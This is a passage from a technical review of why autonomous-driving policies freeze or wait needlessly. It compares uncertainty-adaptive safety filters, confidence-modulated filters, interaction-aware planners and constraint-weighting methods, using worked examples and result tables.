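Here *h* is the current margin, Δ*h* is its predicted change by the next check, and λ is the barrier setting. The formula adds two terms to the ordinary barrier condition. The correction *ŵ* allows for errors in the prediction, and the slack δ(σ) depends on the policy's total uncertainty σ. Total uncertainty now comes from adding the two variances, so it rises whenever one kind of uncertainty rises and the other stays the same.

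The correction is needed because the filter assumes that other vehicles keep a constant velocity. Suppose the margin is 20 and λ is 0.1, so the margin may shrink by 2 before the next check. If the filter predicts that an action will shrink it by 1.8, the action passes. But if *ŵ* is −0.5, the predicted shrinkage becomes 2.3, and the action fails unless there is at least 0.3 of slack.

Li and colleagues trained a small neural network to supply this correction, using random driving, before they trained the policy. With the correction included, the predicted changes in margin matched the real ones with an *R*² of at least 0.98 (1 would be a perfect match). But *R*² was calculated on the whole change in margin, so much of the accuracy could come from the original prediction. A trained policy also drives differently from a random one, so the network may be less accurate in the situations that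 the policy creates.

The slack follows a rule with two parts:

$$\delta(\sigma)=\begin{cases}\eta\,(\sigma_\ell-\sigma) & \text{if }\sigma<\sigma_h\\[4pt] \eta\,(\sigma_\ell-\sigma_h)-2\eta\,(\sigma-\sigma_h) & \text{if }\sigma\ge\sigma_h\end{cases}$$

The thresholds σ_ℓ and σ_h are the 95th and 97.5th percentiles of uncertainty, and the gain η sets how strongly the filter responds. Slack is positive below the 95th percentile, which loosens the filter, and negative above it, which tightens the filter. Beyond the 97.5th percentile, the filter tightens twice as fast.

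Suppose the gain is 1 and the two percentiles are 10 and 12. An uncertainty of 4 gives a slack of 10 − 4 = 6, and an uncertainty of 11 gives 10 − 11 = −1. An uncertainty of 14 gives (10 − 12) − 2 × (14 − 12) = −6.

For example, suppose two vehicles are 6.7 metres apart and the filter requires 5 metres. Li and colleagues measure the margin in squared distance, so it is 6.7² − 5², or about 20. With λ = 0.1, ten checks a second and no correction, a filter without slack would let the vehicles approach each other at about 1.5 metres a second.

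| Uncertainty | Slack | What the filter allows before the next check |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | +6 | Approaching at up to 6.3 m/s |
| 11 | −1 | Approaching at up to 0.7 m/s |
| 14 | −6 | Only moving apart, at 2.9 m/s or more |

Positive slack weakens the safety guarantee. With a constant slack of +6, the margin could fall from 20 to 12, 4.8 and then −1.7 over three checks, leaving the vehicles closer than the required distance. An ordinary barrier condition never permits a negative margin if the prediction is right and the car can always carry out a permitted action. A smaller slack would weaken the guarantee less, and the filter's safety buffer could offset some of the effect. Li and colleagues don't list the gain among their settings, so the size of the slack in their experiments is unclear.

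Slack also has the most effect at close range. At a margin of 400, the ordinary condition already allows a fall of 40 before the next check, so a slack of 6 makes little difference. At a margin of 20, the condition allows a fall of only 2, and the same slack raises that to 8. This could help with the standoffs that fixed filters cause between nearby vehicles, but it also loosens the filter most when there is the least time to recover from a mistake.

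### What the adaptive filter added

Li and colleagues' ablation tests help separate the filter's contribution from the policy's. The first version in the table is an ensemble form of soft actor-critic. The second trains on the worst quarter of outcomes. The third, RUDC-T, adds the adaptive filter and uses the truncated Taylor barrier.

| System | Task | Success | Frozen | Violation | Average speed |
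|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble soft actor-critic | Random destination | 78.9% | 5.9% | 15.2% | 7.9 m/s |
| Risk-sensitive policy, no filter | Random destination | 89.4% | 0.1% | 10.1% | 7.8 m/s |
| RUDC-T | Random destination | 92.3% | 3.2% | 4.5% | 7.3 m/s |
| Ensemble soft actor-critic | Dense left turn | 73.2% | 4.5% | 28.5% | 8.1 m/s |
| Risk-sensitive policy, no filter | Dense left turn | 83.3% | 1.2% | 15.5% | 7.5 m/s |
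| RUDC-T | Dense left turn | 86.3% | 5.8% | 7.9% | 6.7 m/s |

Adding the filter roughly halved the violation rate in both tasks. In a hundred drives to random destinations, it prevented about six violations and caused about three more freezes. In a hundred left turns in dense traffic, it prevented about eight violations and caused about five more freezes. The car's average speed fell by 6% in the drives and 11% in the left turns.

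Li and colleagues found that adding the filter raised the success rate by only about 3 percentage points, while the risk-sensitive policy raised it by about 10. In dense left turns, the filter's 3-point gain was well within the variation in the results. RUDC's high success rate therefore comes mostly from a better policy, and the filter mainly improves safety. RUDC-E, a version with the exponential barrier, gave similar results, so the benefit doesn't depend on one choice of barrier.

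The filter ran fast enough for these tests, as the slowest decisions took less than 60 of the available 100 milliseconds. Its optimisation accounted for about 44% of the system's computing time.

It is harder to tell whether the filter leaves confident actions alone. Li and colleagues plotted uncertainty against the size of the filter's corrections and looked for the level of uncertainty at which the corrections became noticeable. The paper gives this level as 0.79 for the fixed filter, but the next sentence gives it as 13.7 and compares that with 7.5 for the adaptive filter. The adaptive filter started to intervene at much higher uncertainty than the fixed filter if 0.79 is right, but at lower uncertainty if 13.7 is right.

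The scene with three crashed vehicles doesn't show whether a safety filter can relax when the policy is confident. The car braked, crept around the wreck and yielded to another vehicle as uncertainty rose, then accelerated again once uncertainty fell. But the barrier margin also shrank as the car approached the wreck, and that alone would make a fixed filter intervene.

### The missing control

The filter gets extra slack whenever uncertainty is below the 95th percentile, which is about 95% of decisions if the test traffic resembles the traffic Li and colleagues used to calculate the percentile. RUDC is therefore looser than a fixed filter most of the time, and its looseness also varies with uncertainty. The comparison with the fixed filters does not separate the effects of these two differences.

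Separating the effect of the uncertainty estimate from the effect of the slack itself would require testing a filter with constant slack. In the worked example, the slack could be fixed at +6. Whenever the adaptive filter's slack is +6 or less, the constant filter permits every action that the adaptive one does, and sometimes more, so with the same policy it should stop the car less often. The uncertainty estimate would be useful only if it prevented violations that the constant filter allowed.

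Li and colleagues' experiments already cover both extremes of constant slack. With random destinations, the fixed truncated Taylor filter, which has no added slack, froze the car in 86.2% of drives and had a violation rate of 4.6%. Without the filter, which is like having unlimited slack, the car froze in 0.1% of drives and the violation rate was 10.1%. Suppose a constant slack between these extremes froze the car in 3% of drives. If its violation rate were about 5%, RUDC's uncertainty estimate would have added almost nothing, but if the rate were 9%, the estimate would have prevented about half the violations.

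This control is especially important because the fixed filters' settings came from a search for few violations, which favours strict filters. The researchers would also need to train a new policy with each constant slack, because RUDC's filter is active during training. Early in training, RUDC had more violations than the fixed-filter versions, which Li and colleagues attribute to its freedom to explore near the edge of the safe region. A filter that was always looser would also give the policy some of that freedom.

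Every version would need the same learned correction for prediction errors. The paper doesn't specify whether the fixed filters had it. Another useful control would apply RUDC's own slack values in random order. This filter would be just as loose on average, but its slack wouldn't depend on the policy's current uncertainty.

### A racing car with two fixed settings

In *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies*, Borquez and Fisac (2026) used a simulated racing car to compare a strict fixed filter, a loose fixed filter and one that varies between the two according to the policy's confidence.

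The policy trained on tracks with gentle left-hand corners and was tested on tracks with sharper corners and right turns. Its confidence was measured with an *autoencoder*, a network that compresses an observation and tries to rebuild it. The autoencoder had learned from the policy's own observations, so a poor reconstruction suggests that the current view is unfamiliar.

Their filter raises the barrier setting λ from 0.08 when confidence is lowest to 0.55 when it is highest, instead of adding slack. If the filter's model of the car is accurate, the margin never becomes negative at either setting. A confident policy can therefore get more freedom without losing the safety guarantee.

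Borquez and Fisac ran 60 laps with each filter at normal grip and another 60 on a slippery track. On the slippery track, the filter still assumed normal grip, so its guarantee no longer applied.

| Filter | Crashes, normal grip | Lap time, normal grip | Crashes, slippery | Lap time, slippery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 23.6 s | 60 | – |
| Fixed, strict | 0 | 31.4 s | 0 | 31.3 s |
| Fixed, loose | 0 | 30.4 s | 10 | 31.9 s |
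| Adjusted by confidence | 0 | 30.2 s | 0 | 30.8 s |

At normal grip, the car lapped 1.0 second faster with the loose fixed filter than with the strict one, and 1.2 seconds faster with the adjusted filter. The 0.2-second difference is no larger than the reported variation in lap times, so keeping the filter loose throughout gave nearly all the benefit. On the slippery track, the car crashed on ten laps with the loose filter and timed out on two more. With the adjusted filter, it completed every lap and was half a second faster than with the strict one.

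These results support the idea that confidence can indicate when a loose filter is risky. But the autoencoder can't measure grip. It helped because the sharp corners, where low grip was most dangerous, were also unfamiliar. If a familiar corner were icy, confidence would probably stay high, so the filter would stay loose.

Borquez and Fisac call their results preliminary, and they tested only two fixed settings. A setting of 0.2 might have prevented all the crashes on the slippery track and been almost as fast as the adjusted filter. Their filter also protects the car only from the edges of the track, and the strict setting increased lap time by just 4% at normal grip. At an intersection, a strict filter can make the car miss a gap and wait for another, so it could slow the car much more.

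### When the filter has no permitted action

A filter that tightens under uncertainty can require something the car can't do. At an uncertainty of 14 in the slack example, the vehicles had to move apart at 2.9 metres a second. If the car is driving toward the other vehicle, it can't stop and reverse within a tenth of a second. That leaves the filter with no action to permit when the policy is least reliable.

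Both Tongji papers acknowledge that physical limits on the car's controls can break the safety guarantee. Li and colleagues plan to use barrier functions that account for these limits. They also note that their filter uses only the current state and action, so its corrections can differ sharply from the policy's original action. Yu and colleagues add that their filter guarantees safety for only one step at a time.

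Kim, Kee and Panagou (2025), in *Learning to Adapt Control Barrier Functions Under Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty*, check a new barrier setting before they apply it. Their method repeats four steps as the vehicle moves:

1. It generates several candidate settings close to the current one.
2. Three neural networks predict the risk and progress that would follow from each candidate over a short period.
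3. The method discards a candidate if the networks disagree too much, or if any of them predicts too high a risk in the worst 5% of outcomes.
4. It applies the remaining candidate with the best predicted progress.

Here the uncertainty is about the filter's setting, whereas the Tongji systems measure uncertainty about the policy's action. This addresses the danger of loosening the filter more directly, because a policy can be confident in an action while the filter's new setting is about to leave the car with no way to stop. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) also uses information from outside the policy, adjusting a filter according to the filter's own prediction errors.

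Kim and colleagues set their limit on disagreement with *conformal prediction*, which uses separate test examples to control how often a threshold raises a false alarm. They used 200,000 simulated runs for each type of vehicle to choose a limit that at least 95% of familiar runs should never exceed. USDC instead ranks uncertainty against recent values, so it treats some decisions as highly uncertain even in completely familiar traffic, as the percentile rule for expert advice does. Kim and colleagues' 95% figure covers only familiar situations, so it doesn't show how many unfamiliar ones their method would catch.

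In simulations that included drones and a simple car model, the method was less cautious than fixed barrier settings. It also had fewer safety failures than aggressive fixed settings, counting both collisions and cases where the filter found no permitted action.

The published experiments have not yet tested any of these filters in real traffic. In the Tongji simulations, all the other vehicles use versions of the same driver model. Li and colleagues plan further tests with a wider variety of road users.

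## Is missing confidence the real cause of overcaution?

The idea that policies are overcautious because they lack confidence estimates competes with an older explanation. In *Unfreezing the robot*, Trautman and Krause (2010) studied robots that stop in front of crowds. They concluded that predictions about individual people, and the uncertainty in those predictions, "have little to do with the frozen robot problem". In their view, the robot stops because its planner doesn't account for people making room. A car at an intersection could wait for the same reason, or because its safety constraints conflict, it commits too late, or something blocks its view.

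### Why a perfect forecast can still stop a robot

In the *freezing robot problem*, a planner classifies every path as unsafe, so the robot stops or makes needless detours even though a usable path typically exists. One suspected cause is what *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) calls an "uncertainty explosion". The further ahead the planner predicts, the larger the area each person might occupy, until these areas together cover every path.

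Trautman and Krause tried a method that narrows the robot's predictions, and it still produced highly overcautious behaviour. Uncertainty in the predictions is therefore not the whole explanation for overcaution.

Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, explains this with an extreme case, in which the planner knows exactly where all *n* people will walk. If *f* is the robot's path and *z*₁, …, *z*ₙ are the people's actual paths, the planner minimises

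$$J(f)=c(f,z_1,\dots,z_n)$$

where *c* is the length of the robot's path plus penalties for collisions. The formula contains no uncertainty. But the room stays the same size as the crowd grows, so the people's paths fill more of it, and even the robot's best path becomes more costly. Uncertainty makes this worse by spreading each person over more of the room. Better individual predictions can bring the cost down to the level in the formula, but no lower.

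Suppose three people, each half a metre wide, walk abreast and evenly spaced down a corridor 3 metres wide. The gaps beside and between them are 37.5 centimetres wide. A robot half a metre wide doesn't fit through any of these gaps, so even a planner with a perfect forecast stops. Yet the corridor has 1.5 metres of free width, and the robot could pass if one person moved over slightly.

This argument is about dense crowds. Trautman accepts that reducing uncertainty works in sparse enough crowds, so "little to do with" is too strong as a general claim. *Frozone* (2020) also reduces freezing in moderately dense crowds without assuming cooperation. It steers the robot around areas where the robot is likely to get stuck, which a car can't do if it has to cross a particular lane.

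Trautman ran 488 robot tests in a university cafeteria at busy times. At densities near one person per square metre, a planner that modelled cooperation performed about as well as people steering the robot by remote control. A state-of-the-art planner that did not model cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often. Its caution contributed to the danger, and in one run the robot hit a wall while trying to get out of people's way.

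### The same mistake in a left turn

Suppose a left turn takes five seconds and the policy requires a two-second margin. An oncoming car is 60 metres away and travelling at 10 metres a second, so it will arrive in six seconds. That leaves a margin of only one second, and the policy waits.

Now suppose the driver would respond to the car turning by slowing steadily to 8 metres a second over two seconds. The oncoming car covers 18 metres in that time and needs another 5.25 seconds for the remaining 42. It arrives after 7.25 seconds, so the margin is 2.25 seconds and the policy could have made the turn.

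The policy's prediction was correct as long as the car waited, because the other driver then had no reason to slow down. Data from a thousand such waits would confirm the prediction and make the policy more confident. *Conditional Prediction by Simulation for Automated Driving* (2025) describes the same problem in dense merging traffic, where an automated car stops because its predictions don't account for how other vehicles would react to its plan.

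This criticism applies more directly to safety filters than to critics. A critic learns the value of going by training on drives in which the car went, so its estimate already includes the effect of any simulated drivers slowing down. In Li and colleagues' 2026 experiments, the other drivers yielded according to right of way, but the filter predicted their motion as if they kept a constant velocity. The car often froze under the fixed filters, which fits Trautman and Krause's explanation, but the filters' strict margins could also have caused the freezing.

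### When the driver doesn't yield

An advocate of confidence estimates could reply that other drivers' reactions are another source of uncertainty. If the critics were trained on few examples of drivers reacting to a turning car, their value estimates for the turn should differ, and that difference is a good reason to wait.

The reply matters most when the plan depends on the other driver. Suppose the oncoming car is only 45 metres away. If the driver holds 10 metres per second, the car arrives after 4.5 seconds, half a second before the turn is over. If the driver brakes at 2 metres per second squared for two seconds, it arrives after 6.8 seconds. A wrong guess about the driver leaves half the required margin when the car is 60 metres away, but can cause a crash when it is 45 metres away.

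Even a large amount of favourable data may not justify that turn. If all 100 drivers in the training data yielded, as many as 3% of drivers in general might not yield.

Trautman gives a similar warning about his own field. He argues that a robot would be "overaggressive and potentially dangerous" if its planner predicted how people respond to the robot's path and assumed that they always give way. *Mixed Strategy Nash Equilibrium for Crowd Navigation* (2024) criticises later methods for often assuming that people will cooperate.

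Trautman's own model treats the robot as a member of the crowd and predicts everyone's path together. If someone doesn't make room, the model gradually stops predicting that they will, and the robot goes around them. A robot at walking pace has time to change course this way, but a car already halfway across a lane may not. The car therefore needs to predict the other driver's reaction and estimate how reliable that prediction is.

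### Planners that expect a reaction

Recent tests of this idea mostly use planners that plan a few seconds ahead, carry out the first step and then plan again, rather than policies trained under a cost limit. *Situation-Aware Interactive MPC Switching for Autonomous Driving* (Qi, Aori and colleagues, 2025) compared several such planners in simulated encounters with one other driver, either cautious or aggressive.

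The robust planner prepares for the worst the other driver could do. The reactive planner accounts for how each type of driver would respond to the car. A probing planner also chooses actions that help reveal the other driver's type.

Suppose the car starts with a 50% probability that the other driver is cautious, then edges forward. Cautious drivers visibly slow down 80% of the time when this happens, and aggressive ones 10%. The probability that this driver is cautious rises to 0.40 ÷ 0.45, or 89%, if they slow down, and falls to 18% if they don't.

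At an intersection without traffic lights, the car crossed first in 2.6% of runs with the robust planner, 23.9% with the reactive planner, which considers the other driver's reactions, and 48.5% with a probing planner. A higher share isn't always better, because crossing first is the wrong choice against some aggressive drivers. The simulated driver followed the same kind of model that the reactive and probing planners used to predict its behavior, an advantage they wouldn't have on a real road.

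*Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (Mustafa, Bouzidi and colleagues, 2026) uses a learned model of traffic instead. For each plan the car might follow, the model generates several ways the other vehicles could respond, and the planner weighs the delay and collision risk across all of them. In simulated merges, the car succeeded in 75% of runs and took 11.8 seconds, compared with 37.5% and 13.0 seconds for one of the other planners.

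Their results also support the reply about unreliable drivers. When merging from an on-ramp, planners that predicted other drivers' reactions without properly allowing for uncertainty collided in 15% to 25% of runs, because their predictions were too optimistic.

Mustafa and colleagues call uncertainty about another driver's intentions epistemic, because the car can reduce it by acting. More training data wouldn't reduce it, though, because the missing information is about that particular driver.

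Probing has also worked with small physical cars. In *Dual Control for Interactive Autonomous Merging with Model Predictive Diffusion* (2025), a car had about 15 metres to merge, and only one of two other vehicles would let it in. The car merged faster when it actively learned which one would yield than with the two comparison methods, and it kept similar minimum distances. Each method had only 12 trials.

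An interaction-aware car can also save time when it yields. *A Real-Time Generalized Nash Equilibrium Framework for Interaction-Aware Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a left turn in which the automated car slowed to about 2 metres a second, let the oncoming car pass and then turned behind it without stopping.

### Safety constraints that cancel out

A car can also hesitate because its safety constraints require conflicting actions. Suppose a cyclist cuts across in front while another car follows a metre behind. The constraint for the cyclist pushes the policy toward braking, and the constraint for the following car pushes it toward accelerating. If the two pushes are equally strong, they cancel, and the policy learns nothing from the encounter.

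Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BAP-SRL*, found that some constraints often pushed in opposing directions while they trained a standard Lagrangian policy. They argue that this can leave a car paralysed or make it switch back and forth between actions. Their method gives each constraint *k* a weight between 0 and 1. With their settings, and leaving out a tiny constant, it is

$$w_k=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(3\Delta_k+\ln\lambda_k+\rho_k)}}$$

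Here Δₖ measures the current danger, λₖ is the constraint's Lagrange multiplier, and ρₖ is a fixed priority, which is 0 for a cyclist and −2 for a vehicle behind. If both multipliers are 1, and Δₖ is 0.5 for the cyclist and 0 for the vehicle behind, the weights are 0.82 and 0.12, so the push toward braking is now clearly stronger. The weights are used only during training.

Lian and colleagues tested each policy at an intersection in the CARLA simulator, with a cyclist running a red light, a tailgating car and a third car alongside. They measured time to goal only for successful drives. PPO is a standard learning algorithm, and CRPO is another way of handling the constraints.

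| Method | Collisions | Time to goal | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraints | 44.0% | 14.7 s | 14.2 km/h |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 23.0% | 17.9 s | 11.2 km/h |
| PPO-Lagrangian with CRPO | 16.5% | 16.7 s | 12.8 km/h |
| BAP-SRL | 9.0% | 16.9 s | 13.3 km/h |

BAP-SRL had fewer collisions than the ordinary Lagrangian policy and was a second faster. Loosening a constraint would normally save time but cause more collisions, so the better balance between constraints seems to have helped. The method doesn't estimate the policy's epistemic uncertainty, so at least some delay can be removed without such an estimate.

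The experiment provides little evidence about cars that freeze, however. The success rates for the three manoeuvres are consistent with 77 successes in 100 drives for the ordinary Lagrangian policy and 91 for BAP-SRL. Together with the collisions, these account for every drive, so there were no timeouts for BAP-SRL to reduce. The intersection also had traffic lights, and the car knew every vehicle's true position.

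One variant did seem to become overcautious. When Lian and colleagues removed the measure of current danger, average reward fell from 68.3 to 20.2, and they suggest the car became too cautious to use safe gaps. It also collided in 18% of drives, twice as often as the full system.

### Acting at the right moment

A delay in committing can cause unnecessary waiting even when the policy estimates a gap correctly. Suppose a gap lasts 6.5 seconds and crossing takes 5 seconds. A car that moves at once gets across with 1.5 seconds to spare, but one that takes 2 seconds to commit has to let the gap pass.

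Li, Wu and He (2024), in *Act Better by Timing*, add a second learned policy that estimates how many steps the car should wait before acting. The car then blends the action its main policy proposes with that of a cautious rule-based driver:

$$\text{action}=\beta\,a_{\text{policy}}+(1-\beta)\,a_{\text{cautious}}$$

The share β should be large when the best moment to act is now and small when it is later. The paper's formula for β does the reverse, but subtracting its result from 1 gives values that fit the description. With that correction, β is 1 if the car should act at the next step, 0.5 if it should act in two steps and about 0.15 if it should act in four. Suppose the policy proposes accelerating at 2 metres per second squared and the cautious driver proposes braking at 1.5. The car then accelerates at 0.25 if it should act in two steps and brakes at about 1 if it should act in four.

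In 2,000 simulated drives through an intersection without traffic lights, the success rate was 90.9%, compared with 67.4% for soft actor-critic alone. But the average crossing time rose from 18.2 to 26.2 seconds. The timing improved mostly because the car waited longer, which suggests the original policy was reckless rather than overcautious.

Li, Wu and He also claim that their method avoids the freezing caused by overly cautious rules. Checking this would require results for the rule-based driver alone and separate counts of timeouts and collisions, but their results table includes neither. The experiment is good evidence that timing affects success, but it doesn't show that better timing cures overcaution.

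### Edging forward to see

When a hedge or parked truck hides the crossing lane, waiting may provide almost no new information. Suppose a car's front sensor is 4 metres from the middle of that lane, and the corner of a hedge is 3 metres to the left of the sensor and 3 metres from the middle of the lane. The sensor can see only 12 metres along the lane to the left. If the car edges forward half a metre, the sensor can see 21 metres, and if it edges forward 85 centimetres in total, the sensor can see 63. For a vehicle approaching at 10 metres a second, the warning time rises from 1.2 seconds to 6.3.

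*Merging at tricky intersections gets easier for self-driving cars* (Matheson, 2019) describes a system from MIT and the Toyota Research Institute that uses this effect. The system divides the road into short segments and estimates the probability that a vehicle occupies each one. Hidden segments raise the estimated risk of pulling out, so the car nudges forward until it can see them. The system also estimates whether an approaching driver has had time to notice the car.

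The researchers ran more than 100 trials with remote-controlled cars turning left at an obstructed intersection in a model city. The cars avoided collisions in 70% to 100% of cases, depending on the conditions. Some competing models collided in every run, but a system that fails in up to 30% of cases is still far from ready for the road. The article gives no waiting times, but it mentions that lingering in the middle of the intersection increased the risk, so at some point the car has to stop edging forward and either go or stay put.

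A confidence estimate could show that the policy is uncertain about what is behind the hedge, but standing still as a fallback doesn't reduce that uncertainty. A closeness penalty or a strict filter can also prevent the small forward movement that would give the car's sensors a view past it.

### What would fix each kind of waiting

These causes can produce the same stationary car, but they need different remedies.

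| Why the car waits | Would more training data help? | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| It has never met a horse-drawn cart | Yes | Data on carts, with caution until then |
| It can't tell whether this driver will yield | Very little | Watching or probing the driver, or accepting some risk |
| It assumes that drivers won't react | Only if the model can represent reactions and the data include them | Predictions that depend on the car's own action |
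| Its cost penalises harmless closeness | No | A different cost |
| Its constraints cancel out | Not by itself | Better priorities between constraints |
| Something blocks its view | No | Edging forward |

With a closeness penalty, a policy can be fully confident and still overcautious. Suppose every crossing takes the car within 2 metres of vehicles safely stopped in the next lane, and the cost function penalizes being that close. Five critics with unlimited data would all predict the penalty exactly, so their disagreement would be zero. The car would still wait if the penalty exceeded the cost limit. It would also wait if the critics agreed on an inflated cost estimate that exceeded the limit.

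Lian and colleagues use a cost that may avoid this. It depends on the *time to collision*, the time until two vehicles would hit each other if they kept moving as they are. The cost is zero when that time is above 1.5 seconds, so a stopped vehicle beside the car's path should add no cost. All their constrained policies used this cost, so the experiment doesn't show how much difference it made.

A confidence-based method can reduce waiting even when missing confidence didn't cause it. If a filter is too strict because it ignores how other drivers react, loosening it whenever the policy is confident will let the car go more often. That result would seem to confirm that missing confidence was the cause, even though predicting the other drivers better might have worked just as well.

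### An experiment to separate the causes

A useful experiment would start with one policy that has a closeness penalty, a filter that assumes constant velocity, and no confidence estimate. Researchers would then change one part at a time:

- To test confidence, they would let the filter loosen when the critics agree. A control would apply the same amounts of slack in random order, which the tests of RUDC lacked.
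- To test interaction, they would make the filter predict how other drivers respond to the proposed action, while keeping its margins the same.
- To test the cost, they would replace the closeness penalty with one based on time to collision.

Researchers should also test the changes in combination, because one cause of overcaution can hide the effect of fixing another. A filter that predicts other drivers will yield won't help much if the policy has already learned from the closeness penalty to stay back. Testing every combination of the three changes takes eight versions, plus the control.

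Researchers need to test every version at several levels of strictness, so that they can compare waiting times and frozen rates at the same collision rate. The tests would also have to be much larger than most published so far, because reliably distinguishing a 2% collision rate from a 3% one takes about 3,800 drives per version.

The traffic should include situations in which the explanations predict different results. If missing confidence is the main cause, the first change should outperform its random control. If the main cause is ignoring other drivers' reactions, the second change should help most in dense traffic with drivers who slow down, even when those drivers are thoroughly familiar. If the main cause is the cost, the third change should help most where vehicles pass close by without being on a collision course.

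Researchers would also need to include some drivers who don't yield and who behave differently from those in training, to find out whether the time saved depends on wrongly expecting others to yield. They could directly measure how many waits were overcautious by rewinding the simulator to each wait and having the car cross instead.
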